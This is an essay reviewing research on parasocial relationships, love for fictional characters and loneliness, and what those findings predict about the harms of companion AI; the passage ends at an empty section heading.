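# What research on attachment to fictional characters predicts about the harms of companion AI

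## Attachment to characters, companion AI and the problem of transfer

People form lasting attachments to figures who are unaware of them, such as radio hosts, film stars, the heroes of novels and animated singers. Media psychologists have studied these bonds since the 1950s. Companion AI is much newer. The term covers any conversational AI system that a person uses as a friend, partner or confidant, whether it is a dedicated app such as Replika or Character.ai or a general assistant not sold for that purpose. Research on characters and celebrities could help predict how companion AI may affect people, but nearly all of it concerns figures that never answer. The problem of transfer is whether a finding about characters also holds for companion AI, and the answer may well differ from one finding to the next.

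### Parasocial interaction and parasocial relationships

The term "para-social" comes from *Mass Communication and Para-Social Interaction*, Horton and Wohl's 1956 essay in the journal *Psychiatry*. They used it for a "seeming face-to-face relationship between spectator and performer". One of their cases was *The Lonesome Gal*, an American radio show whose seductive-sounding host complained about her lack of a love life. Male listeners sent her sackloads of marriage offers each week, according to Giles's *The changing nature of celebrity relationships*. Horton and Wohl described such relationships as "one-sided, non-dialectical, controlled by the performer, and not susceptible of mutual development". Non-dialectical means, roughly, that there is no back-and-forth. Schramm's *Parasocial Interactions and Relationships* explains that this is because the audience's reactions do not reach the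 performer.

Researchers now distinguish parasocial interaction from parasocial relationships. Parasocial interaction is the feeling of being in contact with a media figure while watching, reading or playing. A parasocial relationship is a lasting one-sided bond that continues between exposures. Groszman (2020), in *Revisiting parasocial theory in fan studies*, explains why the distinction matters. A relationship can grow out of observation alone, without any sense of contact, and a person can maintain it while knowing that it is one-sided. If the relationship were only a series of interactions, each of them an illusion, a devoted fan would look close to deluded.

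Horton and Wohl thought that, for most people, these bonds complement an ordinary social life. They considered the bonds pathological when they replace all of a person's real relationships, or when they continue "in absolute defiance of objective reality", as with a fan who expects the star to return the feeling. The defiance criterion is hard to apply to a chatbot, because a user who expects an answer does get one. Only some further belief, such as that the system is in love, could count as defying reality. The replacement criterion carries over more easily, because it concerns the rest of the user's life and doesn't depend on what the figure can do. Groszman cautions that the 1956 text is an essay of ideas and opinions with little research behind it. Its line between the healthy and the pathological was therefore a proposal for others to test.

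### Where a chatbot falls among Giles's three orders

The psychologist David Giles later sorted parasocial encounters by the kind of figure involved. A first-order encounter is with an actual person, such as a newsreader. A second-order encounter is with a character an actor plays, such as a detective in a television series. A third-order encounter is with a purely fictional figure with no human counterpart, such as an anime heroine. Karhulahti and Välisalo (2021), in *Fictosexuality, Fictoromance, and Fictophilia*, report and largely accept Giles's view that third-order encounters are parasocial but never social in the usual sense, since nobody can have a social relationship with a fictional figure.

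A chatbot fits this scheme badly. Only the third order is available, since no person is speaking and no actor is playing the part. A companion's name, face and life story are often fiction, but it also has a system behind it that composes replies to what the user has just said, and an anime heroine does not. Karhulahti and Välisalo anticipated part of this problem when they allowed that the object of a person's love may be a video-game character able to respond "by some concrete means".

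The scheme also shows how little of the older evidence concerns fictional characters. Schramm, Liebers and colleagues (2024), in *Research trends on parasocial interactions and relationships with media characters*, reviewed 281 studies from 2016 to 2020, of which 65% dealt with non-fictional figures, 22% with fictional characters and 13% with both. Karhulahti and Välisalo note that researchers who surveyed people's bonds with Harry Potter had to adapt questionnaires to a figure with no human counterpart. Applying a result about a pop star to a chatbot therefore means extending it in two ways, from a living person to a fictional one and from a figure that doesn't reply to one that does.

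### Attachment, compensation and displacement

Psychologists use the word "attachment" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech, where it means fondness. Attachment theory first described the bond between infants and their caregivers, and researchers later applied it to adult relationships. An attached person seeks closeness to a particular figure, turns to that figure for comfort, draws security from them and feels distress at separation. Parasocial attachment is the same pattern toward somebody the person has never met face to face. Karhulahti and Välisalo quote a definition in which the person finds "safe haven and felt security" in that figure.

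*Characterising the Influence of Parasocial Experience on the Media Figures’ Audiences* goes further, describing parasocial attachment as a deep tie marked by "trust, longing, and dependence". This definition is unhelpful for studying harm because it makes dependence part of every attachment. The term "emotional dependence" is better reserved for reliance that the user finds hard to reduce and that causes distress or impairs daily life. A toddler who cries when a parent leaves the room is showing attachment, which isn't considered a disorder. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, list attachment separately from withdrawal, the unpleasant feelings that follow when an activity stops or suddenly shrinks. A user who misses a companion during a week offline might be showing either, so a questionnaire that only asks whether users miss their companion would not distinguish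 the two.

Two hypotheses connect such bonds to a person's dealings with other people. The compensation hypothesis is that people turn to characters or companions to fill needs that other people leave unmet. Horton and Wohl themselves proposed it, writing that the para-social offers the isolated a taste of the "elixir of sociability". If the hypothesis is right, lonely people should take up characters or companions more often and become more attached to them, use should bring some relief, and the bond should weaken when human company improves. *Loneliness to consumption intention* extends the idea to companion apps and adds that personalised replies in real time may strengthen the sense of reciprocity. The hypothesis has never been popular with people who study fans. Groszman cites Joli Jenson's complaint that it casts fans as "psychologically needy", and the evidence on loneliness does not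 fit it neatly.

The displacement hypothesis is that time and feeling spent on a character or companion reduce contact with people. This reverses the order of events, so contact should fall after use rises, including among users who started with plenty of friends. It should recover at least partly if they stop.

Both hypotheses predict that a single survey will find heavy users lonelier than light users, so that correlation cannot distinguish between them. Only studies that follow people over time or assign use at random have much chance of doing so. Both hypotheses may also be true of the same person, who might start talking to a companion out of loneliness and a year later turn down an invitation in order to stay home with it. Hung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Parasocial relationships with artificial intelligence (AI)*, reviewed 39 empirical records and found that the benefits included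 fulfilment of social needs and the risks included displacement of human relationships. They also called for more longitudinal research.

### How companion AI differs from a character

The most obvious difference is that an AI companion replies. Hwang and colleagues identify this ability to "talk back" as what separates AI agents from the older objects of parasocial feeling. More generally, they differ in responsiveness, the degree to which the object of attachment reacts to what a particular person says and does. The Lonesome Gal's listeners could propose marriage to her by post, whereas an AI companion can accept a proposal immediately.

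People also expect things of a responsive AI that they do not expect of a fictional character. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (Borges and Gill, 2026) describes Liv, an AI agent that Borges built and placed in WhatsApp and Signal group chats with friends for two months. One friend was hurt that Liv had not reacted to a photograph of her baby. Because Liv could respond, its silence could look like a slight, whereas a viewer is unlikely to take offence when a soap-opera character ignores her child.

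A companion can also remember. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who use companion chatbots, found that memory gives the relationship a shared past and affects whether users experience the companion as the same entity over time. A reader has a past with a character too, but only the reader remembers it. Unlike a novel, a companion can also start contact by sending unprompted messages or notifications.

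Companions also adapt to each user. After some months of conversation, a companion may have a manner, jokes and references that nobody else would recognise. By contrast, every viewer of an episode sees the same character, and part of the pleasure of fandom is that others know the character too.

Finally, a companion AI's operator can change it. The teenagers in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* interpreted changes to the platform as changes to a relationship they valued. Writers also alter and kill off fictional characters, so the difference is partly one of degree. But viewers can usually still watch the old episodes after a bad final season, while an update can replace a companion's earlier personality altogether.

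Products combine these features in different ways. An app might reply fluently but retain nothing from the previous day's conversation. Forster (2023), in *The Oxford Handbook of Parasocial Experiences*, advises researchers to build theory around what a medium lets people do, and to pay less attention to particular platforms, which change too fast. That seems right for companion AI, where a finding about one app's memory may still be useful after the app is gone.

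### The dispute over the word "parasocial"

*From virtual attachments to real-world fertility desires* reports that the Cambridge Dictionary added artificial intelligence to its definition of "parasocial" in September 2025. The dictionary also made "parasocial" its word of the year. In *Ghosting the Machine*, Banks (2026) calls applying the term to AI a plain mistake, because conversations with chatbots do not meet Horton and Wohl's criteria. The exchange is not one-sided, since each turn depends on the one before, and the machine does not control it alone. Many systems adapt to their users, so there is mutual development, and users put in effort and feel responsible for keeping the companion going. Banks considers an exchange reciprocal if each side's behaviour depends on the other's, even without intention or equality.

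Banks argues that a relationship with a machine isn't parasocial just because the user projects feelings onto it that it doesn't have. People also project inner lives onto their dogs, and we still call those bonds social. If projection were enough to make a relationship parasocial, nearly every relationship would be.

Borges and Gill keep the word "parasocial" "deliberately and without apology". In their view, the concept centers on a person granting social standing to something that cannot return it, however well it converses. A new name would also cut research on chatbots off from decades of relevant work. Griffin and Powell (2025) also describe relationships with smart speakers as parasocial in *Alexa, what do you mean to me?*.

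Liu's *Is Interaction Between Human and Artificial Intelligence-Driven Agents (Para)Social?* (2025) reviewed research that applies the concept of parasocial interaction to AI agents. Liu found that, as systems grow more interactive, researchers tend to misconstrue the concept as being about reciprocity and sociability, and urged them to use it within its intended limits. Borges and Gill accept this caveat but keep using the term. Banks defines the concept in a way that excludes chatbots.

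The two camps disagree partly because they define "parasocial" differently. Banks defines it by the structure of communication, while Borges and Gill define it by the absence of anyone who could care back. A chatbot may take part in an exchange without having an inner life, which would make the relationship parasocial under the second definition but not the first. Banks's definition of reciprocity is also deliberately very thin, and an automated telephone menu would arguably satisfy it. Meeting that definition shows that an exchange takes place, but not that it does for a person what human exchange does. The company behind the companion is also involved in the exchange, because it can rewrite the companion. This gives it a role like that of the performer in Horton and Wohl's account, where the interaction is "controlled by the performer".

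Banks has the stronger argument on measurement, though. One of the constructs that Hwang and colleagues took from media research is the sense that oneself and the other party are aware of each other. For a television viewer this is an illusion, but a chatbot user who reports it is at least partly describing how the product works, since the system processes and answers what the user types. The same score would mean different things in the two groups, so comparing them directly would be misleading. It is safer to keep "parasocial" for media figures and to describe bonds with companion AI by what they involve.

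### A test for transfer

Agreeing on the word would not settle the question of harm. Whether a finding about attachment to characters applies to companion AI depends partly on whether the mechanism behind it requires a character who cannot respond. For example, people in love with fictional characters, which researchers call fictophilia, often describe pain at being unable to interact with them. A companion that talks removes much of the cause, so we should expect that pain to weaken or take another form. If the mechanism does not require an unresponsive character, the finding has a fair chance of holding for companion AI, and the AI's memory and adaptation to the user might even strengthen the effect.

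Whether the findings transfer also depends on how closely the people studied resemble users of companion AI. Karhulahti and Välisalo drew on 71 English-language forum discussions, many of them started by people who wondered whether their feelings were normal. People uneasy or curious enough to post may resemble the heaviest users of companion apps, but probably not an office worker who chats with a general assistant on the train. Results from adults also may not hold for teenagers.

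Longing, jealousy and grief can be intense without harming anyone. Losing sleep, work or friends is a harm, and so is spending more than one can afford or having a habit one wants to break and cannot. Studies of fans measure feelings far more readily than harm, and it is easy to mistake one for the other when the feelings look strange to outsiders.

*When TV neighbours become good friends* examines fans' grief when the soap opera *Neighbours* ended, starting from the expectation that a stronger bond makes the ending hurt more. Viewers never expected the characters to answer them, so their grief is explained by the loss of a familiar figure rather than the loss of replies, and the same pattern should appear when a company shuts down a companion. However, fans of a soap opera lose it together and can console one another, whereas a companion's user may be mourning a personality that nobody else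 ever met. This suggests that research on fans could underestimate users' grief. The research supports the prediction that users will mourn, more deeply where the bond was stronger, but grief is not in itself harm. Predicting harm would require other evidence, such as users still sleeping badly or avoiding their friends months after the shutdown.

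## Love for fictional characters: the fictophilia studies

Some people fall in love with a character from a cartoon, novel or game and stay in love for years. Karhulahti and Välisalo studied this attachment, which is called fictophilia. Some people who feel it prefer to call themselves fictosexual or fictoromantic. It is probably the closest precedent for romance with an AI companion, because the beloved is invented and the person in love usually knows it. There is little research on it, and most of the evidence comes from a study of forum posts, a survey of anime fans and one question a Japanese association asked students.

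### The forum study

Karhulahti and Välisalo collected their material in the first half of 2018. They searched Google and Yahoo for "fictophilia", "fictosexual" and "fictoromance" together with words such as "crush", "obsession" and "forum", then followed the search engines' and forums' recommendations. They found 71 threads, dated from 2009 to 2018, on 28 public forums. Of these threads, 28 came from general discussion forums, 17 from mental health forums, 10 from asexuality forums, and eight each from fan forums and hobby forums.

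The threads contained 1,667 messages. Karhulahti read them first and proposed seven themes. Välisalo then coded the messages in detail, producing 1,296 codes in 44 families, and the two compared results and agreed on five themes. During peer review they read another 24 threads that had appeared since 2018 and found no need for a sixth. The list is therefore probably complete for forums of this kind, but it doesn't show how common each theme is among people who love a character and never post about it.

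The posters were anonymous, self-selected and writing in English, and the researchers knew nothing about them beyond what they mentioned. Only 23% of the messages on the general forums came from people in love with a character, compared with 54% to 68% on the other types of forum. The researchers had no comparison group, such as ordinary fans or people with a hopeless crush on a colleague, and they didn't measure sleep, work, friendships or well-being. The study is good evidence of what fictophilia can be like and what troubles people about it, but it doesn't show whether people who love a character end up worse off than they would otherwise have been.

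### Knowing that the character is fictional

Karhulahti and Välisalo found few signs that anyone confused fiction with reality. One poster had been in love for years with a man from a comedy cartoon and described him as "kind of a random character". Another loved Monika, a character in a visual novel (a game told mostly through text and still pictures). The poster acknowledged that her affection was "all fake and scripted" but, in the same post, begged for a miracle that would make her real.

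Karhulahti and Välisalo call this the "fictophilic paradox". People know that the character does not exist, love the character anyway and suffer because of the gap between what they know and what they feel. One poster called the knowledge "agonizing". "Paradox" may be too strong a word, since widows know that their husbands are dead and go on loving them, and nobody finds that contradictory. Still, knowing that the character does not exist is important, because it separates fictophilia from erotomania, a disorder in which a person falsely believes that somebody returns their love. Neither the World Health Organization's diagnostic manual nor the American Psychiatric Association's lists fictophilia as a disorder, and Karhulahti and Välisalo saw no reason in their findings to change that.

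Fictophilia may still be harmful in some cases. The person in love with the cartoon man couldn't focus at school, got nothing productive done and reported "extreme stress" on a relationship, but wrote in the same post that the constant fantasising "honestly doesn't bother me". Lost schoolwork is a harm even if the student feels fine about it, so a questionnaire that measured only distress would have missed this case. A single post can't establish that the fantasising caused these problems, because someone who is already miserable at school might think about a cartoon instead.

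### Stigma, fan activities and asexuality

Many posters were ashamed. They wrote on forums because they felt they couldn't tell anyone they knew, and some feared they were mentally ill. Outsiders sometimes encouraged that fear; one wondered whether such feelings might be a symptom of schizophrenia. One poster had been with a boyfriend for about a year and a half and had spent most of that time trying not to think about characters. The poster had recently failed to keep this up, and admitted to feeling more for the characters than for the boyfriend.

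Other posters were happy with their feelings, though they often said so to defend them. One described a crush on Natsuki, another visual-novel character, nine months after a break-up, calling it "a little spot of happiness" and a model of what to look for in a future partner. Encouraging replies often comforted people who had asked for advice. Karhulahti and Välisalo suggest that being unable to talk about such feelings may itself reduce well-being, which is plausible, but their data couldn't test it.

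The posters expressed their love much as ordinary fans do. They daydreamed, drew the character, wrote stories and bought plush dolls and keychains. One had a quotation from the character tattooed. But not all of them considered themselves fans, and many saw the bond as more than fandom. Much of this activity makes up for the fact that the character can't reply, since a person who wants a conversation with the character has to write both sides of it. An AI companion can reply, so its users may spend less time inventing and more time talking.

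Posters also debated whether a person can be asexual and still desire a character. An earlier online survey that Karhulahti and Välisalo quote found that asexual women were especially likely to report fantasies about fictional human characters. Only about a fifth of asexual respondents were in a relationship, compared with 64% of the others. Karhulahti and Välisalo infer that love for a character may sometimes compensate for a missing partner. But the figures are equally consistent with some people not wanting a human partner, in which case the character isn't replacing anyone. Compensation also doesn't easily explain the posters who were married with children, for whom the character seems to have been an addition. Others were probably teenagers with no experience of relationships, and several people looked back on the love as something they had learned from or grown out of.

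### Characters as supernormal stimuli

The fifth theme borrows the idea of a supernormal stimulus from the study of animal behaviour. Such a stimulus exaggerates something an animal naturally responds to, and can attract the animal more strongly than the real thing. In 1983 the zoologists Gwynne and Rentz described male beetles trying to mate with beer bottles, apparently because the bottles resembled very large females. Karhulahti and Välisalo suggest that fictional characters may affect people in a similar way. Designers can give a character flawless looks, a vivid personality and unfailing competence, and people posting on every type of forum named such qualities as reasons for their love.

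The comparison works better for looks than for emotional safety, which was perhaps the most common reason posters gave. They pointed out that a character cannot reject, betray or disappoint them. This safety is the absence of a risk that comes with loving a person, rather than an exaggerated signal like the beetle's bottle, and people could value it without any special response to perfect faces. We should also be cautious about the posters' accounts, since people are often wrong about why they fell in love.

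A company can easily make an AI companion beautiful and charming, so that part of a fictional character's appeal should carry over. A fictional character also feels safe, partly because it never answers. An AI companion can refuse a request, misunderstand a confession or become colder after an update, so it will feel as safe only if its operator makes it reliably agreeable and keeps it that way.

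### Which characters anime fans fall for

Anime fans use the words "waifu" and "husbando", from the English "wife" and "husband", for a character they regard as a partner or would like to. Dolan (2026), in *Psychology study sheds light on the phenomenon of waifus and husbandos*, describes a survey by Connor Leshner, Stephen Reysen and colleagues of 977 fans who had one. About 78% were men, the average age was roughly 26 and more than half lived in the United States. The researchers tested whether four possible reasons for choosing the character (appearance, personality, role in the story and similarity to the fan) predicted sexual attraction, emotional connection and feelings of genuine love.

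The results were similar to what one would expect for attraction between people. Appearance predicted sexual attraction, personality and similarity predicted emotional connection, and all three predicted love. Men reported more sexual attraction and women more emotional connection. The survey took place at a single point in time, so the order of events is uncertain. Fans who are already in love may well start to notice more similarities between themselves and the character.

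A character's role in the story predicted none of the three feelings. The researchers had thought it might, because people tend to like what is familiar and protagonists get more screen time than minor characters. Dolan takes this to mean that a character's attributes matter more than its prominence. That may be right, but screen time is a poor measure of how much time a fan spends with a character. Everybody in the sample already had a favourite, and someone devoted to a minor character can spend all evening rewatching the same three scenes and looking at fan art. The finding is therefore no evidence that hours of contact are unimportant, including for companion AI, where the companion always has the leading role.

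Leshner told Dolan that getting to know a character over hundreds of hours of anime is "functionally similar" to talking to a chatbot, except that the chatbot can feel more responsive and offers more customisation. These differences are large. If similarity does produce emotional connection, a companion that picks up its user's interests and sense of humour could become more lovable every month, whereas a fan has to find a character who is already similar.

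There is some evidence that the look of anime characters still appeals to people in a companion. In *Character style and relational judgments in human–AI romance*, women reported more intimacy with 2D anime partners than with partners that looked like 3D cartoons or realistic humans. The partners also differed in their voices and profiles, so the drawing style may not explain the whole difference.

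### How common romantic feelings for characters are

The best figures on how many people have such feelings come from the Japanese Association for Sex Education, which has surveyed students roughly every six years since 1974. Its *青少年の性行動の不活性化と多様性* (2019) reports that the 2017 survey collected questionnaires from 12,925 students at junior high schools, high schools and universities. In the schools, surveyors the pupils had never met handed out the forms in envelopes, and the teachers generally left the room. Participation therefore depended much less on interest in the subject than it does in forums and fan communities, which can't be used to estimate how common such feelings are. The schools and university lecturers still had to agree to take part.

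The share of students who said they had ever had romantic feelings for a game or anime character ranged from 13.1% of junior-high boys to 17.1% of university women, and was slightly higher among girls and women at every stage of education. BBC Science Focus' *Japanese people still aren't having sex. And nobody knows why*, describing a 2025 review of 38 publications on sexual inactivity in Japan, gives 14% to 17% for students aged 16 to 22. The two ranges agree if junior-high pupils are excluded.

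These figures show that romantic feelings for a character are fairly common among Japanese students, at about one in seven. They are not rates of fictophilia, because they would include a student who had a two-week crush on a character at age twelve but exclude one who had loved the hero of a novel for five years. Lasting love is presumably rarer, but nobody has a good estimate of how much rarer.

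The Japanese Association for Sex Education asked the question again in its 2023–24 survey. Its *ポストコロナ時代の青少年の性行動* (2025) lists the question but gives no result. The association published the full findings in July 2025 as a book, *「若者の性」白書*. The 2017 figures alone cannot show whether such feelings are becoming more common.

### The Japanese debate

Japanese writers have argued since the 1980s about otaku, the devoted fans of anime, manga and games, and whether something is wrong with those who desire characters. A common view is that characters are less trouble than people. Meiji University's *The Factors Contributing to Sexlessness* attributes young people's lack of sex to "mendokusai", roughly "I can't be bothered". On this view, romance takes effort, while images and videos carry no responsibility.

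The 2017 student survey gives this view little support. Students who had never had sex could choose reasons from a list, and the most common in every group was not having a partner, followed by feeling too young, according to the Japanese Association for Sex Education. Not wanting to bother reached the top five only among university men, where it came fifth. But some of the students without a partner may not have bothered to look for one.

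The critic Hiroki Azuma offers a less moralising explanation, which Karhulahti and Välisalo quote at length. Azuma argues that otaku have been surrounded by sexual images of characters since their teens and have learned to respond to them, as anybody could with similar training. Azuma's framework also links these feelings to addiction. Karhulahti and Välisalo doubt that the comparison with drugs fits and prefer the broader idea that people can acquire new needs. Learning probably plays some part, but it can't be the whole explanation, because most of the students in the 2017 survey presumably grew up with the same games and cartoons and never fell in love with any of the characters.

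The psychiatrist Tamaki Saito argues that otaku know characters are fictional but have no interest in ranking fiction below reality. He says they can be feverishly enthusiastic and sober at once, and that they understand their own desires better than their critics do. The forum posts support his claim that otaku can tell fiction from reality, since hardly anyone was confused about what existed. They give less support to his claim about sobriety, because many posters were far from composed. Karhulahti and Välisalo draw from Saito the idea that people suffer when they try and fail to bring a character into reality, while those who accept the character as a cultural product can live with their love quite well. This would explain why some posters were in agony and others content, but nobody has tested it.

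Patrick Galbraith and the sociologist Yuu Matsuura object to treating the preference as a deficit. Critics have called desire for characters antisocial because it takes people away from one another. In Karhulahti and Välisalo's summary, Galbraith replies that otaku have different values from a society that prizes "productive" relationships between humans. Matsuura calls the assumption that normal sexuality is directed at flesh-and-blood people "human-oriented sexualism". The fictosexual people whom Matsuura interviewed described pressures much like those that asexual people face, and some of them did not want an interactive relationship with a character, so we shouldn't assume that everyone who loves a character will use companion AI.

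In *Otakuism and the Appeal of Sex Robots*, Appel, Marker and Mara (2019) tested part of the stereotype by randomly assigning 261 people to read about a sex robot, a nursing robot or a genetically modified organism. Keener anime and manga fans found all three more appealing. This looks more like a general openness to new technology than a particular desire for artificial partners.

Galbraith and Matsuura are right that preferring characters to people is not in itself a harm, and that critics who call it a deficit assume what they need to prove. But their argument is about what a society should accept as normal, so it doesn't settle whether a particular person is losing sleep or friends. Someone can have a legitimate orientation and also a habit that has become excessive, whether they are attracted to characters or to humans.

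### Two predictions for companion AI

The first prediction is that reminding users that a companion isn't real will not prevent attachment by itself. The forum posters knew their characters weren't real, but they fell in love and stayed in love anyway. This finding doesn't depend on the characters being unable to reply, so it has a good chance of holding for a companion that can. If anything, a companion's replies should make reminders less effective, because the next affectionate message may arrive seconds after the notice.

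People who love a cartoon character know he is a drawing, but a user who keeps getting fitting, affectionate replies from a companion AI may come to believe that the system loves them or that a human is typing. A reminder could correct that belief, and losing it might weaken the bond. The prediction that reminders won't weaken attachment is therefore safest for users who already understand what they are talking to. It would be wrong if a trial that assigned reminders at random found clearly weaker attachment among those users. Reminders could also hurt some of them, since the poster who found the character's non-existence "agonizing" was suffering from the same fact that a reminder repeats.

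One poster did lose a crush after hearing from a real person. The poster had fallen in love with Morgaine, the heroine of novels by C. J. Cherryh, and then to some extent with Cherryh, and wrote her a letter. Cherryh sent a kind reply, and the crush ended. The poster explained that the reply had made it clear that Cherryh was a separate person. A companion that mostly follows its user's lead is unlikely to weaken an attachment in this way, and so is a line of text stating that the companion is software.

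The second prediction is that stigma will account for part of the distress that users of companion AI report. The shame on the forums came from what other people thought or might think, and this should carry over to companion AI because people can disapprove of love for a chatbot as easily as love for a fictional character. The chatbot's responsiveness might change the amount of stigma, however. Outsiders may be more sympathetic because a conversation looks something like a relationship, or less sympathetic because the user seems to have fallen for a product's flattery.

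Because a companion AI responds, it also changes what people can do about their shame. Forum posters had to look to other people for sympathy, and some found it. Akihiko Kondo, who held a wedding with the virtual singer Hatsune Miku in 2018, later founded an association where fictosexual people can meet. Companion AI users can instead confide in the companion and get comfort at once. That may well help, but it also removes a reason to seek out people who would understand, so stigma could push users further from human company. This is conjecture, and the forum study provides no evidence for or against it.

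Stigma won't explain every harm, since it has little to do with the pain of loving someone who doesn't exist or with neglected schoolwork. To find out how much it explains, researchers could compare users who are equally attached to their companions but differ in whether they can talk about them with a friend. If the prediction is right, those who keep the companion secret should be more distressed. But people with understanding friends tend to be happier anyway, so a better study would follow the same users from before they tell someone until some months afterwards.

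## Parasocial bonds and loneliness

The compensation hypothesis predicts both that lonely people form stronger bonds with media figures and that these bonds relieve their loneliness. Either could be true without the other. A lonely man might get attached to a detective on television and stay just as lonely. Researchers have mostly tested the link between loneliness and attachment with surveys, and the benefits of attachment with short experiments.

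### The social surrogacy experiments

Derrick, Gabriel and Hugenberg (2009), in *Social surrogacy*, ran the best-known experiments on whether these bonds help. They hypothesised that a favourite television programme can give people a sense of belonging when they have no real company. Gabriel, Valenti and Young (2016), in *Social Surrogates, Social Motivations, and Everyday Activities*, compare this to Harlow's infant monkeys, which took comfort in cloth stand-ins for their mothers.

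The researchers first asked 701 undergraduates which of 31 solitary activities they would turn to when lonely. The science blogger Neurocritic (2009) reports in *All I need is a TV show* that watching a favourite programme was among the top six, along with listening to music and sleeping. The students also reported feeling less lonely while they watched. Gabriel and colleagues add that the pattern did not hold for watching whatever happened to be on, which suggests that distraction alone doesn't explain it.

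In the next study, half of 102 students wrote about a fight with someone close to them, and the other half listed objects in their homes. Everyone then wrote about either a favourite programme or whatever was on television. Students who had recalled a fight spent longer writing about a favourite programme than about an ordinary one. Derrick and her co-authors took the extra time as a sign that the students wanted the programme's company, but upset people may spend longer writing about any pleasant subject.

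A third study, with 116 participants, measured feelings directly. Recalling a fight lowered people's self-esteem, worsened their mood and made them feel more rejected. Gabriel and colleagues report that these effects disappeared among participants who then wrote about a favourite programme. Neurocritic, however, describes the result for feelings of rejection as only a trend, meaning that it was not statistically significant. This weakens the case considerably, because feeling rejected is the closest of the three outcomes to loneliness.

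The last study in University at Buffalo's *A Warm TV Can Drive Away Feelings of Loneliness and Rejection* (2009) had 222 participants and compared essays about a favourite programme with essays about filler television or an academic success. The success was a useful comparison because remembering it should also be pleasant. The study found that participants expressed less loneliness and exclusion after writing about the favourite programme.

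Nobody in the three essay studies watched television. Stein, Liebers and Faiss (2022) point out in *Feeling Better…but Also Less Lonely* that the researchers also never measured whether participants had a bond with anyone in the programme. Gabriel and colleagues themselves class television programmes as "social worlds" and treat parasocial relationships as a separate kind of surrogate. The comfort may have come from a familiar story and setting as much as from attachment to a character.

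### Later experiments

Sunami's (2021) doctoral dissertation, *Playing Alone, Feeling Connected*, adapted the third experiment to video games. In its *Study 2*, 359 players spent three minutes writing about a time when somebody close had rejected them. Some then wrote about a role-playing game with a story and characters, and the rest about a game with neither, such as Tetris. The two groups ended with nearly the same sense of belonging, averaging 6.37 and 6.27. The difference was about 0.05 standard deviations, well below the 0.35 that Sunami had chosen as the smallest effect worth caring about.

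This is good evidence against a large benefit, but there may have been little lost belonging left to restore. Players who wrote about games without characters felt as much belonging at the end as at the start. In an earlier experiment, the same rejection essay had sharply reduced belonging, so people probably recovered within a few minutes whatever they wrote about. A beloved character might still speed up that recovery, but the study could not detect this because it took no measurement between the two essays.

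For Study 3, Sunami built a game that took about half an hour to play and gave some of its 344 players a companion called Sashu, who guided them and healed them in battle. Having Sashu made no difference to players' sense of belonging, but it also made them no more likely to report a bond with a character. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what such bonds do, and half an hour may be too short to form one.

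Stein and colleagues randomly assigned 151 German-speaking adults and teenagers to write for at least four minutes about a favourite media character of their choice, write about a close friend or relative, or solve puzzles. Momentary loneliness, measured before and afterwards on a five-point scale, fell by 0.24 points among those who wrote about a real person, but by only 0.03 among those who wrote about a character and 0.04 among those who did puzzles. Bad mood fell by 0.21 in the real-person group, 0.19 in the character group and 0.07 in the puzzle group.

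Thinking about a character improved people's mood about as much as thinking about a friend did, but it had no visible effect on loneliness. The difference in mood from the puzzle group was only just statistically significant, and part of it may have arisen because some participants found the brainteasers irritating. Most participants weren't very lonely to begin with, but that can't fully explain the lack of effect on loneliness, because thinking about a real person did reduce loneliness in the same experiment.

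These findings are easier to reconcile with the television experiments if a favourite character mainly cheers people up. Someone who has just remembered a quarrel will feel better after a pleasant distraction, which could look like restored belonging. The weak result for rejection in the third television study fits that reading. The fourth study fits it less well, because it found fewer signs of loneliness even when the comparison was another pleasant memory. Stein and colleagues also did not upset their participants first, so a character might help after a rejection without reducing ordinary loneliness much.

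People who have such bonds tend to rate them highly. In Lotun, Lamarche and colleagues' *People perceive parasocial relationships to be effective at fulfilling emotional needs* (2024), ten YouTube creators invited their viewers to rate how well different relationships met their emotional needs. According to PsyPost's *YouTubers can fulfill emotional needs better than casual friends, study suggests*, viewers ranked a YouTuber they felt strongly attached to above a casual acquaintance but below someone they were close to. These viewers were fans of the creators who recruited them. Their answers show that they value these bonds, but the experiment by Stein and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that such bonds also make them less lonely.

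### Are lonely people more attached?

In *Antecedents and Effects of Parasocial Relationships*, Tukachinsky, Walter and Saucier (2020) pooled 120 studies from four decades and found no significant link between social deficiencies, such as loneliness, and the strength of parasocial relationships. They concluded that these relationships extend social life rather than replace it.

If characters substitute for real relationships, the people whose social needs are least met should be the most attached to them. If attachment to characters is instead an extension of ordinary social life, people relate to characters using the same abilities and preferences they use with everyone else, so someone who makes friends easily might also grow fond of characters easily. The meta-analysis also supports the extension view, since parasocial relationships were strongly related to things that help real friendships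 form, such as feeling similar to the other person.

Even with an average close to zero, some lonely people may be compensating, turning to characters because they have no one else. Others may be lonely because they find it hard to feel close to anybody, probably including characters. If both groups are common, they would cancel out in a survey.

The type of loneliness also seems to matter. Stein and colleagues note that the same meta-analysis did find a link with more immediate social needs, which even a person with plenty of friends can feel on a given evening. The correlation was 0.41, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. PsyPost's *Longitudinal study shows how parasocial relationships changed over time* describes research that surveyed 166 people four times between April and June 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. In Stein and colleagues' summary, people who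 kept strictly to social distancing were especially prone to intense parasocial experiences, whether or not they had said they lacked real-life ties.

People may also turn to characters because the people they already spend time with might hurt or reject them. Murray and colleagues (2025), in *When Do Real-World Rejections Motivate People to Seek Out Symbolic Social Bonds*, combined four diary studies of 2,794 people in the United States and Britain during the first six months of the pandemic. Each day, participants recorded how hurt or rejected they felt, how much time they spent with friends, family and partners, and how much they spent on favourite programmes, books and celebrities. Those who spent more time with people who might hurt or reject them also tended to spend more time on these favourites. A separate survey of 691 people found a similar pattern.

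These people weren't isolated, and some may have wanted to be alone. Murray and colleagues argue that people who can't get away from hurtful company look for safety in bonds that carry little risk of rejection. Many of the forum posters in love with characters said something similar about emotional safety. But time spent watching a favourite programme is only a rough measure of a bond, and someone stuck at home with a bad-tempered partner during a lockdown had little else to do.

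Two recent surveys link loneliness to stronger parasocial bonds. *Physical activity and adolescents' parasocial relationships with virtual idols* (2026) found the link for virtual idols, performers presented as animated or synthetic characters, and *Adaptation of Parasocial Relationships in Social Media Scale* (2026) found it for figures on social media. Two surveys can't overturn the null result from a meta-analysis of 120 studies, but the older research mostly predates figures who post every day and sometimes answer their followers. If loneliness matters more when a figure seems to respond, the null result could be a poor guide to companion AI.

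### Why romance may be different

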